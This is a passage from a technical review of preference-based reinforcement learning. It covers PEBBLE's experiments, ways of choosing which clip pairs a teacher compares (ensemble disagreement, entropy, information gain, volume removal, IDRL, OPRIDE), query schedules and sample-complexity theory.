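Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested PEBBLE on three locomotion tasks from DMControl (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped) and six manipulation tasks from Meta-World, with ten runs for each. A scripted teacher that never erred answered the queries. They compared PEBBLE with SAC trained on the true reward, as a ceiling, and with Preference PPO, their own PPO-based version of the 2017 method.

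With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched the ceiling on the locomotion tasks and beat Preference PPO, even though Preference PPO had more labels. Answering 1,400 queries would take a person 70 minutes to two hours at the three to five seconds per answer that the contractors needed in 2017.

This number of labels is no lower than in 2017, when agents with 700 to 1,400 labels came close to training on the true reward or slightly passed it. The figures can't be compared directly, because the older experiments used other versions of the tasks and their ceiling was a weaker learner trained on the true reward. The case for PEBBLE rests on its comparison with the baseline that Lee, Smith and Abbeel ran on the same tasks. Part of its lead there must come from SAC, which usually needs far fewer steps than PPO even when both see the true reward. That helps the user, but it doesn't show much about whether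 PEBBLE learns more from each label. The normalised returns in *B-Pref* are a fairer test, and PEBBLE stayed ahead in most environments there too.

Manipulation needs many more labels. *B-Pref* gives PEBBLE budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 queries on Meta-World. At the same speed, a person would need 17 to 28 hours to answer 20,000 queries, which explains why nearly all results on these tasks use answers from programs.

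To find out which part of PEBBLE did the work, Lee, Smith and Abbeel added the parts in turn on Quadruped. Relabelling brought a large improvement over SAC with stale rewards. Adding the exploration phase made learning faster still and raised the final return. They put the second gain down to the teacher seeing more varied behaviour, which leads to a better-shaped reward. (Their test of ways to pick queries belongs to the next section.)

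The first result fits the argument about stale targets well, and Muslimani and Taylor (2024) provide independent support in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, where performance suffered when part of the buffer kept its old rewards. The explanation of the second result is less certain, because an agent that has explored for 10,000 steps starts with more varied experience in its buffer, which could speed up learning even if the teacher's labels were no better. *B-Pref* controls for this by giving the exploration phase to every method, including the SAC and PPO agents that train on the true reward. Results from a single task with a single body also can't show how much either part matters elsewhere.

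### Human teachers

The human experiments with PEBBLE were small, and the authors themselves were the teachers. Besides training the two-legged Walker with 200 queries, they taught three behaviours that had no reward function. A cart learned to swing a pole after 50 queries, the Quadruped learned to wave a front leg after 200, and the Hopper learned to backflip after 50. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 queries to teach their Hopper to backflip.

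That ratio is impressive, but it compares single demonstrations by experts, who knew the algorithm and could tell which half-formed movement was likely to become a flip. There is also no true reward to score the agent with, so the evidence is a video of it doing the trick. These experiments show that a person can get such behaviour out of PEBBLE with a few hundred answers or fewer, but not how often this works or how well it works for other teachers.

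Muslimani and Taylor later tested PEBBLE with 16 people who were not authors. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, using 40 queries, and twelve taught a cart to swing up and balance a pole, using 48 (three people did both). Each person read instructions, practised, and then compared two-second clips for two agents, one trained with PEBBLE and the other with Muslimani and Taylor's own variant. Before the first question, the variant trains the reward model to give low reward to steps from a random policy. On both tasks it did significantly better than PEBBLE, in either the final return or the return over all of training.

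This points to a gap in PEBBLE's preparation. The exploration phase improves the clips, but the reward model still starts from random weights, which is a serious handicap with only 40 labels. The result may not carry over to harder tasks. The researchers chose these two tasks because they need few answers, and twelve of the sixteen participants worked in AI or machine learning.

The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Even 96 answers at five seconds each take only eight minutes, so most of the time was presumably spent on instructions, practice and waiting for the agents to train. An agent that learns in fewer steps therefore saves the person answering time, even if it asks as many questions.

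### What early reward models leave in the critic

Relabelling corrects the rewards in the buffer but does not change the networks already trained on the old ones. On Walker, SAC makes about 20,000 updates between the first and second feedback sessions, each on 1,024 stored steps, while the buffer grows from 10,000 steps to 30,000. The critic therefore trains on each of the first 10,000 steps around 1,100 times, using rewards from a model that has had one session of labels. With a budget of 500 queries, that session provides 50 labels to train reward networks with more than 100,000 weights each. When the corrected rewards arrive, the critic has to unlearn what it learned from the earlier ones.

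Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that deep reinforcement learning has this weakness even when the reward never changes. Agents that train on a growing store of experience tend to overfit the earliest part and then make poor use of what comes later. Periodically resetting part of the agent's networks helped in Atari games and DMControl. The problem is harder for an agent with a learned reward, because its early rewards are wrong as well as few.

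Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, treat this as two problems. The reward model overfits its labels, so they soften the labels to keep the model from becoming too certain about any one answer. The critic also tends to overestimate $Q$. The actor looks for actions with a high $Q$, and some rarely tried actions will have a high $Q$ by mistake. They therefore compute a second, more cautious estimate from state-action pairs that the buffer supports well, and use it to restrain the policy. In their tests, the critic was more accurate than those of earlier methods.

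Liu and colleagues instead adjust the reward model according to how well the critic predicts the teacher's answers. Their method, Meta-Reward-Net, uses the critic's $Q$ at the first step of each clip as a stand-in for the clip's total reward, and puts the two values into the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the teacher's answer. It then makes a trial update to a copy of the critic with the current learned reward, checks how well the copy predicts the labels, and changes the reward model in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The method also keeps training the reward model with the ordinary loss on the labels.

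The teacher judges 50 steps of behaviour that may come from a much older policy, whereas $Q$ estimates the return from following the present policy after the first step, long past the end of the clip. A clip that starts badly and recovers could therefore have a low $Q$ and still be the one the teacher prefers. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that Meta-Reward-Net clearly outperforms PEBBLE, with the largest gap when labels are few. Muslimani and Taylor ran both methods on nine tasks with small budgets and found PEBBLE comparable to the other preference-based methods, including Meta-Reward-Net, though they had given all of them 50,000 extra steps of random behaviour to start from.

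## Asking about the pairs on which the reward models disagree

Relabelling and early exploration get more out of each label, but PEBBLE still has to pick the clips that the teacher sees. By the second feedback session on Walker, the buffer holds 30,000 steps, which contain about 28,000 different 50-step clips and therefore roughly 400 million pairs. The teacher compares only 100 pairs in a typical session. Labels for most of the pairs would barely improve the reward model, because it already predicts the answer or the two clips hardly differ. Many methods therefore look for pairs whose answer the reward model can't yet predict, usually by finding those on which the members of the ensemble disagree.

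### From candidates to queries

Christiano and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2017. The system draws ten times as many random pairs of clips as it needs, scores each pair, and sends the highest-scoring tenth to the teacher. Scoring takes little compute. For a session of 100 queries, three reward models rate 1,000 pairs of 50-step clips, which makes 300,000 rewards. SAC processes that many stored steps in about 300 updates, and on Walker it makes 20,000 updates between sessions.

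Methods differ mainly in the score. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compare six ways of choosing:

- *Uniform sampling* uses no score and takes pairs at random. It is the baseline that the others have to beat.
- *Disagreement* is the variance of the ensemble's predicted preferences. If model $i$ gives probability $\hat P_i$ that the teacher prefers the first clip, and $\bar P$ is the average of the three, the score is $\frac{1}{3}\sum_i (\hat P_i - \bar P)^2$.
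- *Entropy* needs only one predictor. The score is $-\hat P \log \hat P - (1-\hat P)\log(1-\hat P)$, which is highest, at 0.69, when $\hat P$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the prediction approaches certainty.
- *Coverage* ignores the reward model and spreads the queries out. It joins all the states in a pair into one long list of numbers (2,400 of them for Walker) and measures the distance between lists. It then chooses queries greedily, so that no candidate lies far from the nearest chosen one.
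- *Disagreement plus coverage* first keeps the pairs with the highest disagreement and then picks a spread-out subset of them.
- *Entropy plus coverage* does the same with entropy.

Disagreement compares predicted answers, which is different from comparing rewards. Suppose three models put the first clip ahead by 3, 6 and 9. Their rewards differ a lot, but their predictions are 0.95, 0.998 and 0.9999, so the pair scores almost zero. That makes sense for choosing queries, since all three models expect the same answer and hearing it would change them very little. (RUNE, which uses disagreement to guide exploration, measures the spread of the rewards themselves.)

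### Toss-ups and ignorance

Suppose we have to choose which of two pairs to ask the teacher about. For pair A, the three models each give a probability of 0.5 that the teacher prefers the first clip. For pair B, they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so the entropy of the average prediction is 0.69 for both pairs, the highest possible value. The disagreement is 0 for pair A and 0.107 for pair B.

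In pair B, one model predicts 2.2 points more reward for the second clip, and another predicts 2.2 points more for the first. At least one of them is wrong, and a label can correct it. If the teacher prefers the first clip, the loss pushes the three models with strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and their predictions move closer together. In pair A, the same answer pushes all three models with a strength of 0.5. If the two clips really are equally good, the teacher's choice was random, and the label on the next similar pair may push the models back.

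The difference is clearer when the answer is a tie. In pair A every prediction already matches a tie, so the push is zero and the query is wasted. In pair B a tie pushes the first model up by 0.4 and the third down by 0.4.

Labels reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the answers. Disagreement is meant to measure the epistemic part, while entropy mixes the two. But the teacher may have a preference even when three models all predict 0.5. The models may agree because none of them has learned anything about the clips, for instance if all three give unfamiliar states a reward near zero. Choosing pairs by disagreement would then skip a useful pair that choosing by entropy would pick.

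A scripted teacher that never errs always prefers one clip to the other unless their total rewards are exactly equal. This may be why entropy and disagreement perform so similarly in the published tests. The reward model can still be uncertain about some pairs, because it can't learn very fine differences. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found an example in the driving game Enduro, where the score rises continuously with speed. Their scripted teacher picked a winner even when two clips differed by a single point. The reward model never fitted those answers, and its loss stayed more than four times the lowest possible value. The agent learned to play well anyway, because the model had learned the events that matter, such as crashes. A method that selects by entropy could spend many queries on the one-point differences.

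Lee and colleagues counted how many such near-ties each scheme selects. They trained PEBBLE on Quadruped with 2,000 queries and a scripted teacher that answers "equal" when the true totals of the two clips are close. Disagreement and entropy drew more ties than the other schemes, yet agents trained with them reached higher returns. The arithmetic for pair B explains how ties can help a method that selects by disagreement, but it explains the entropy result less well, since a tie changes nothing when the prediction is already 0.5. Perhaps entropy gained from its other queries, where pairs the model rated as even turned out to have a clear winner.

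### Tests against random choice

Christiano and colleagues kept their three reward models but chose queries at random instead of by disagreement. They used a scripted teacher, with 700 labels and five runs for each robotics task and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game. They call disagreement a crude approximation to uncertainty and say that it made performance worse on some tasks. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) read the same results as a gain on about three quarters of the tasks, or about eleven of the eight robotics tasks and seven games combined. A fair coin gives eleven or more heads in fifteen tosses about 6 per cent of the time, so even this more favourable reading is modest evidence. The 2017 test with a single reward model doesn't settle the question, because it also switched to random queries.

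Ibarz and colleagues tried ensemble-based selection on Atari a year later, but went back to a single reward model and random queries. Ensemble-based selection did no better than uniform sampling and slowed down the reward model's updates, presumably because three networks take longer to train than one. Unlike the 2017 agent, theirs used an off-policy algorithm and, in most experiments, started from human demonstrations. They report the comparison with uniform sampling in one sentence without figures, so a reader can't tell how many games or runs it rests on.

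In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues compared uniform sampling, disagreement and entropy over ten runs with a scripted teacher. They allowed 1,400 queries on the three locomotion tasks. Disagreement and entropy both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but neither helped on Walker or Cheetah. On Meta-World, the three schemes hardly differed on the simpler tasks, closing a drawer and opening a window, but disagreement and entropy generally did better on the others.

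PEBBLE links the gains to the difficulty of the task, which seems right, but the number of queries matters too. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE already matched an agent trained on the true reward on Walker, so better queries could improve almost nothing. A test on Walker with 100 or 200 queries would show more about whether selection helps on easy tasks, and would be closer to what a human teacher could manage.

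These results also affect the previous section's comparison between PEBBLE and its baseline, Preference PPO. PEBBLE picked its queries by entropy and the baseline by disagreement, so query choice was one more difference between them. *B-Pref* removed this difference by using disagreement for both methods.

*B-Pref* has the widest comparison of selection schemes, with ten runs of PEBBLE at budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. The score is the average of the middle half of the runs, to reduce the effect of one very good or very bad run. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute, and adding it to disagreement or entropy gave no improvement. However, all of these runs used Quadruped, the one locomotion task on which selection had already helped in the PEBBLE experiments, so they strengthen that result but don't show how far it extends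 to other tasks.

Kaufmann and colleagues, who surveyed a wider literature, conclude that uncertainty-based selection often seems to do better than random choice. That looks like a fair summary for control tasks. Choosing by disagreement or entropy is a reasonable default when the task is hard and the query budget is small, but a designer shouldn't expect much from it on a task the agent already solves with random queries.

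### Why the gains are often small

Three reward models give a noisy estimate of uncertainty. If their predictions were independent draws from a bell curve, a variance estimated from three of them would typically be off by about 100 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for 42 models. Picking the pairs with the top tenth of scores makes the noise more harmful, because many of those pairs show high disagreement only by chance.

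The scores also become coarser as the reward model becomes more certain. When a scripted teacher never errs, training keeps widening the gaps in predicted reward between clips, so the predictions drift towards 0 and 1. Once all three predictions are close to 0 or 1, the variance is about 0 if the models agree and about 0.22 if they split two against one. A session then has many split pairs with nearly the same score and no good way to rank them.

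A larger ensemble reduces the noise, but its members may still make the same mistakes, because they have the same structure and learn from the same labels. Gleave and Irving measured how serious this is for language models that judge summaries of documents. They trained one model on a large set of human comparisons and used it as an artificial teacher. Knowing the exact probability of each of its answers, they could separate randomness in the answers from errors in the ensemble. They trained ensembles on part of the data and checked whether the pairs with the most disagreement also had the largest errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Disagreement in even the best ensemble accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

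Giving each member a different random sample of the labels, as Christiano and colleagues did, raised the correlation slightly, but within the margin of error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started as copies of one pre-trained language model. Reward models for control tasks start from random weights, so their disagreement is probably a better guide than it was in this experiment. None of the studies above measured this correlation on a control task, although a scripted teacher would make that easy.

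Choosing queries in batches causes another problem, because the system scores all the candidates before the teacher has answered any of them. Suppose the three models disagree about whether a Quadruped that slides on its belly is doing better than one that stands still. Many of the 1,000 candidates may contain some version of that comparison, and they will all score highly. The session could then use 30 of its 100 queries on a question that the first five answers would have settled.

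The hybrid schemes are meant to avoid choosing similar pairs, so it is surprising that they didn't beat plain disagreement or entropy on Quadruped. The pairs chosen by the plain schemes may already have overlapped little, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure this. Or their distance measure may be poor. It compares two clips step by step, so two recordings of the same gait that start half a stride apart count as very different. It also treats a pair as new if the same two clips appear in the opposite order. Lee and colleagues note this flaw but expect it to matter little, because the same two clips rarely come up twice.

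Smaller sessions would also help, since the models would learn from some answers before the system chose the next pairs. But the models would need training more often, and a human teacher would spend more time waiting.

The pairs that a method selects may also be hard for people to answer. A person has to watch two nearly identical clips closely, may take longer than usual, and may end up guessing, whereas a program that adds up true rewards compares them as easily as any others. If the person can't compare the clips at all, the system discards the query and the time spent on it is lost. Kaufmann and colleagues treat ease of answering as a separate goal when choosing queries, because hard questions tire the teacher.

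Once the reward models have seen enough labels, disagreement should handle the kinds of pairs on which people are split better than entropy does. All three models should learn to predict about 0.5 for such pairs, so their disagreement should fall, while entropy would stay at its highest value. Gleave and Irving think this is why entropy failed on their human comparisons of summaries, where some pairs had much noisier answers than others. Still, the tests by Christiano and colleagues and both tests by Lee and colleagues used scripted teachers, so they can't show whether selection saves human time. A method that needed a fifth fewer answers would save no time if each answer took a quarter longer.

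### The same question for language models

Reward models for language models face the same choice, and the evidence there is no more settled. So far, disagreement by itself hasn't reliably beaten random choice. Gleave and Irving let each method pick one pair of summaries from every 16 random candidates, up to 4,096 labels, and neither disagreement nor entropy did significantly better than random choice over five runs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) found that double Thompson sampling needed far fewer queries. This method draws two reward functions at random from the model's range of uncertainty and compares the answers that each one rates highest. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble to choose pairs and then trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset. Random choice raised the score on a reward-model benchmark by 0.278, double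 Thompson sampling by only 0.224 and pure uncertainty by 0.297. They don't treat differences below 0.02 as significant, so pure uncertainty was not significantly better than random choice. Their own method, DeltaUCB, looks for pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other, and it raised the score by 0.339. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, asking about near-ties, and also reports consistent gains over earlier methods. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the language model's own uncertainty instead of an ensemble and trained it without a separate reward model. They found no significant gain in win rate from active selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, where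 their system matched standard training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. It models uncertainty, but it also updates the language model as labels arrive and changes the training signal, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from the choice of queries.

### When to ask

Researchers also have to choose how to spread the query budget over the run. Christiano and colleagues asked most often at the start. On the robotics tasks, the rate of new queries fell to half its initial value after two million steps and to a third after four million. They wanted a good reward model early, but they also needed some labels later, when the agent reached states it hadn't visited before. Ibarz and colleagues used a similar schedule, with 500 queries before training and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps at a falling rate. PEBBLE uses the same number of queries in every session.

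Lee and colleagues tested the even and decreasing schedules and a third, increasing schedule, which has more queries per session as training goes on. With the same total budget, the decreasing schedule doubled the number of queries in the first session and the increasing one halved it. Over ten runs with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes, neither the decreasing nor the increasing schedule made much difference on most tasks, and the even schedule did at least as well.

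This may be partly due to PEBBLE's other features. Early labels guide more of the training, but they compare clumsier behaviour than later labels do. Relabelling reduces the harm of asking late, because a late label also corrects the rewards of old steps in the replay buffer. An agent without a replay buffer might depend more on its schedule. Lee and colleagues suggest a schedule that adapts during training, but they didn't test one.

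The timing of answers can matter more with people, who don't keep to a schedule. In the 2017 Atari experiments, agents trained on human labels often did only about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer labels from the scripted teacher. Christiano and colleagues list uneven labelling as one possible cause, along with mistakes and differences between contractors. When a contractor answers many queries in a short time, the labels are concentrated on what the agent was doing at the time. Christiano and colleagues attribute the agent's irregular progress on Hopper to one contractor's departure from the usual schedule.

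## Choosing comparisons by how much the answer would teach

Disagreement and entropy measure how unsure the reward models are about an answer, but not whether the answer would improve the agent's behaviour. The reward models can split evenly over a pair that shows behaviour no sensible policy would produce. Several lines of work try to score a query by how useful its answer would be, and they differ in how much computation they need and how many assumptions they make.

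### The ideal and its cost

Let $G(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the teacher's true reward, and $\mathcal{D}$ the labels so far. The *expected value of information* of a query is the improvement in return that its answer $y$ should bring:

$$\text{EVOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}, y]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}]$$

The subtracted term is the expected return of the policy that looks best now. The other term is the expected return of the policy that will look best after the teacher answers, averaged over the possible answers. If the same policy would look best after every possible answer, the value is zero, however uncertain the answer is.

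Christiano and colleagues named this quantity as the ideal in 2017 but left it to future work. It is hard to compute because of the maximum inside the average. To score one pair, the system has to refit the reward model and train a new policy for each possible answer. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers, choosing a single query takes 2,000 training runs. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related rule from 2015 that asks the question expected to change the current policy most. It updates the policy for every possible answer, which they found took too much computation for their simulated robots.

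Even an exact calculation of what one query would teach ignores how it combines with later queries, and two queries can be worthless separately but valuable together. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) notes that planning the best whole sequence of queries is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. Practical methods therefore choose one query or one batch at a time, using a score that takes less computation.

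### Rewards with a handful of weights

The calculations become manageable if the reward is a weighted sum of a few features that a designer picks by hand:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features and $w$ holds the unknown weights. In the driving simulator that Bıyık and Sadigh use, the features describe distance to the lane, speed, heading and distance to other cars, so the learner has to find only four numbers. It can represent a probability distribution over them with 1,000 sampled weight vectors. After each answer, the learner uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of every $w$ by the probability of that answer under $w$.

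Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the query that removes the most probability from this distribution before it is rescaled to sum to one. The teacher could give either answer, so they maximise the smaller of the two amounts:

$$\max_{\xi_A,\,\xi_B}\ \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \mid w)] \,\big\}$$

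$P(A \mid w)$ is the probability that a teacher with weights $w$ prefers trajectory $\xi_A$. The method, known as *volume removal*, searches over the car's possible steering and acceleration for the two most useful trajectories, instead of picking them from recorded behaviour. In simulated driving, it approached the true weights faster than both random queries and methods that don't construct their own trajectories.

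The search is slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per query on the driving task and 189 on a simulated swimmer, so a person answering 150 driving questions would wait more than three hours. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generate ten queries at a time. From 500,000 random pairs they keep the 200 with the highest scores, then remove near-duplicates. Their best rule for this, *successive elimination*, finds the two most similar queries left, discards the one with the less uncertain answer, and repeats until ten remain. Batching cut the time to between four and six seconds per query, though the comparison somewhat favours the batch method because it used candidate pairs drawn in advance.

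Batching requires some extra queries. On a simple test system with noisy simulated answers, choosing one query at a time learned fastest, followed by successive elimination. Taking the ten top-scoring queries was the worst of the batch methods, though still better than random. Bıyık and Sadigh also prove that successive elimination removes at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it uses $b\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many queries, where $b$ is the batch size. For batches of ten and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 23 times as many. The proof assumes that nine queries in every batch of ten teach nothing, so the number actually needed should be much lower.

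Ten people then answered 150 queries each on the driving task and on a task in which a robot tosses a ball at baskets. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. Most participants had similar driving preferences, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road. The study did not test another way of choosing queries, so it shows that people can teach the system, but not that volume removal saves them effort.

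### Questions that a person can answer

Volume removal can favor a query that teaches nothing. The average of $1 - P(A \mid w)$ depends only on the average prediction, so the score is highest whenever that average is 0.5, and it ranks pairs exactly as the entropy of the average prediction does. If the teacher is shown the same trajectory twice, every $w$ predicts 0.5. Either answer then halves the probability of every $w$, which removes half the volume, but rescaling restores the original distribution. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that this query has the highest possible score. By their account, volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on a query that scores lower but is more informative.

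Less extreme cases are also hard for human teachers. If a robot knows only that its user's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal would offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. That splits the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. A choice between 2 and 8 also splits the range in half, and most people could answer it.

Bıyık and colleagues choose queries by *information gain* instead, the mutual information between the answer and the weights. For $M$ sampled weight vectors that predict $P_1, \dots, P_M$ with average $\bar P$,

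$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(P_i)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy score from the previous section. $H(\bar P)$ measures how unsure the learner is about the answer, and the average of the $H(P_i)$ measures how unsure the teacher would be if one of the sampled weight vectors described the teacher's taste. A good query has a high $H(\bar P)$ and a low average $H(P_i)$.

The same formula works for an ensemble of reward models, with one prediction from each. For the predictions 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, both terms are 0.693 and the gain is zero. For 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, $H(\bar P)$ is still 0.693, but the entropies of the three predictions are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325, which average 0.448. The gain is 0.245 nats, about a third of the maximum for a question with two possible answers.

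Information gain and disagreement agree on these two pairs but not on all pairs. Predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.0067 and a gain of 0.013. Predictions of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.15 have a smaller variance, 0.0035, but a larger gain, 0.028, so choosing by disagreement would pick the first set and choosing by information gain would pick the other. For the latter, all three models expect the second clip to win, but they differ widely in how unlikely they consider the opposite answer, so getting that answer would be strong evidence about which model to believe. Whether such pairs are worth asking about depends on how often the teacher makes mistakes.

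In simulations with 100 random teachers, information gain found the true weights faster than volume removal on all four tasks. It also drew fewer wrong answers than volume removal, and slightly fewer than random queries. Giving the simulated teacher an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because two identical trajectories are then no longer its best query, but information gain still did better. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports the same result with and without that option.

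For the human test, 15 people taught the driving and tossing simulations and 12 taught a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and on driving and tossing they saw significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. They also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. This is among the better evidence that a selection rule can help people, but the study compared information gain only with a method already known to ask hard questions. It didn't test random pairs, which are often easy to judge.

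The same framework also gives a rule for when to stop asking. A question's score is its information gain minus a penalty, such as one for the time needed to answer it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop once even the best question scores below zero. The methods built on PEBBLE use a fixed feedback budget instead.

This approach needs hand-made features that include whatever the teacher cares about, so someone still has to do part of the work that preference learning was meant to remove.

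### Information about the policy

Learning the reward well everywhere can waste questions. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gathers food for a person in a small grid. It has time for four moves and doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods. Two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn.

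Suppose the variance of the robot's uncertainty is 9 for the cherry and 1 for each other food. A method that tries to learn the reward would have the robot ask about the cherry first. But the difference between the two routes is the value of the apple minus the value of the corn, since the cherry cancels out. Asking about the cherry leaves the variance of that difference at 2. Asking about the apple lowers it to 1, and then asking about the corn lowers it to 0. The robot therefore needs two ratings instead of four to choose a route. If it could ask for comparisons, one reliable answer to "apple or corn?" would be enough.

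*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) had made a similar point, that different weights can lead to the same best behaviour, so the learner needn't tell them apart. Lindner and colleagues turned this idea into a rule that covers general rewards and several kinds of question. Their method, *information-directed reward learning* (IDRL), works in four steps.

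1. Draw several reward functions at random from those that fit the answers so far, and train a policy for each. These are the candidates for the best policy.
2. Find the two candidates $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer carries the most information about that difference, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$.
4. Update the reward model, refresh the candidates from time to time, and repeat.

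They don't try to learn which policy is best. That would require a probability for every possible policy, and it would use questions to tell apart equally good policies.

IDRL did best in tasks where only part of the environment mattered. In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated clips of its behaviour. After 20 ratings, a four-legged robot trained with IDRL fell 2.2 short of the best achievable return, compared with 15 for random queries and 17.2 for queries chosen by information gain about the whole reward. IDRL's reward model was accurate in the places where the competing policies went, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

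The deep-network version is less convincing. On eight standard locomotion and control tasks, with a program answering 1,400 comparisons, IDRL learned faster on average than random choice. It was clearly ahead on Hopper, level on Walker and behind on Half-Cheetah. Part of the average gain came from a wider pool of clips, because IDRL also draws queries from its candidate policies. IDRL trains three extra policies, so it needed about 80 hours on a graphics processor, against 20 for the other methods. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward learned this way may transfer poorly to a new environment, where the neglected parts of the reward might matter.

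### Choosing from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the agent trains only on recorded behaviour, so queries can be chosen from the whole dataset from the start. The reward model then labels the recordings with rewards, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on them.

The usual baseline is OPRL, from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023). It scores a pair by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of reward models that rate the first clip higher. The score measures disagreement by counting votes, so a model that predicts a 0.51 probability that the first clip is preferred counts as much as one that predicts 0.99.

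Before testing it, they checked whether a good reward improved scores on the standard datasets, and on many it did not. On one Hopper dataset, an agent trained on the true reward scored 1,152, and one trained on a constant reward scored 1,193. When most of the recorded behaviour is competent, an offline algorithm does well by copying it. They kept five tasks on which useless rewards clearly lowered the score. On a scale where the true reward scores 100, disagreement raised the score from 78 to 94 on a small maze and from 72 to 86 on a larger one. They conclude that disagreement beat random queries on all five tasks, but on a traffic-merging task they report 110 for random queries and 89 for disagreement. All of these scores are averages of only three runs.

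OPRIDE, the 2026 method of Yang and colleagues, carries IDRL's idea over to fixed datasets. It trains several reward models and, for each, a value function $V_i$ that estimates long-term return. It then asks about the pair of clips with the largest

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|$$

over any two models $i$ and $j$. If model $i$ values the clips at 10 and 4 while model $j$ values them at 20 and 14, the models are far apart but agree that the first clip is better by 6, so the score is 0. If model $j$ values them at 5 and 9 instead, the models disagree about which clip is better and the score is 10.

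Yang and colleagues allowed only ten queries per task, on clips of 50 steps, and averaged five runs. The table gives mean normalised scores.

| Method | Meta-World, ten tasks | Ant mazes, six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OPRL (disagreement) | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Preference Transformer | 31.4 | 50.4 |
| IDRL | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |

OPRIDE's ten Meta-World scores average 67.3, so the printed average looks like a mistake. OPRIDE's lead over IDRL in the mazes is within the variation between runs. Its second new component discounts future reward more heavily where its value estimates vary most, to stop the agent from exploiting errors in the reward.

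A separate test holds this second part fixed and changes only the queries. Across its seven Meta-World tasks, random queries average 58, disagreement 57 and OPRIDE's rule 83. Most of the gain comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where OPRIDE reaches about 79 and the other two rules stay below 30. This supports the argument for asking about policies, at least when only ten questions can be asked. With so few labels, though, a learned reward can be worse than no reward at all. On the task of pushing an object, OPRIDE scored 59.1 and an agent with zero reward everywhere scored 57.5, while OPRL, Preference Transformer and IDRL all scored 31 or less.

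A person can give ten answers in less than a minute, but OPRIDE updates its reward models and value functions after each answer, so the person would spend most of the session waiting.

### What theory guarantees

Proofs about the number of queries need assumptions that deep reward models don't meet. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features, that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and that a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for any reward. Their learner draws a random reward, trains a policy for it, and compares a trajectory of that policy with one from the previous policy. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, it needs on the order of

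$$\frac{\kappa\, d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes eight times as many. The factor $\kappa$ grows with the largest possible gap in total reward between two trajectories, because a teacher who nearly always gives the same answer reveals little about the size of the gap.

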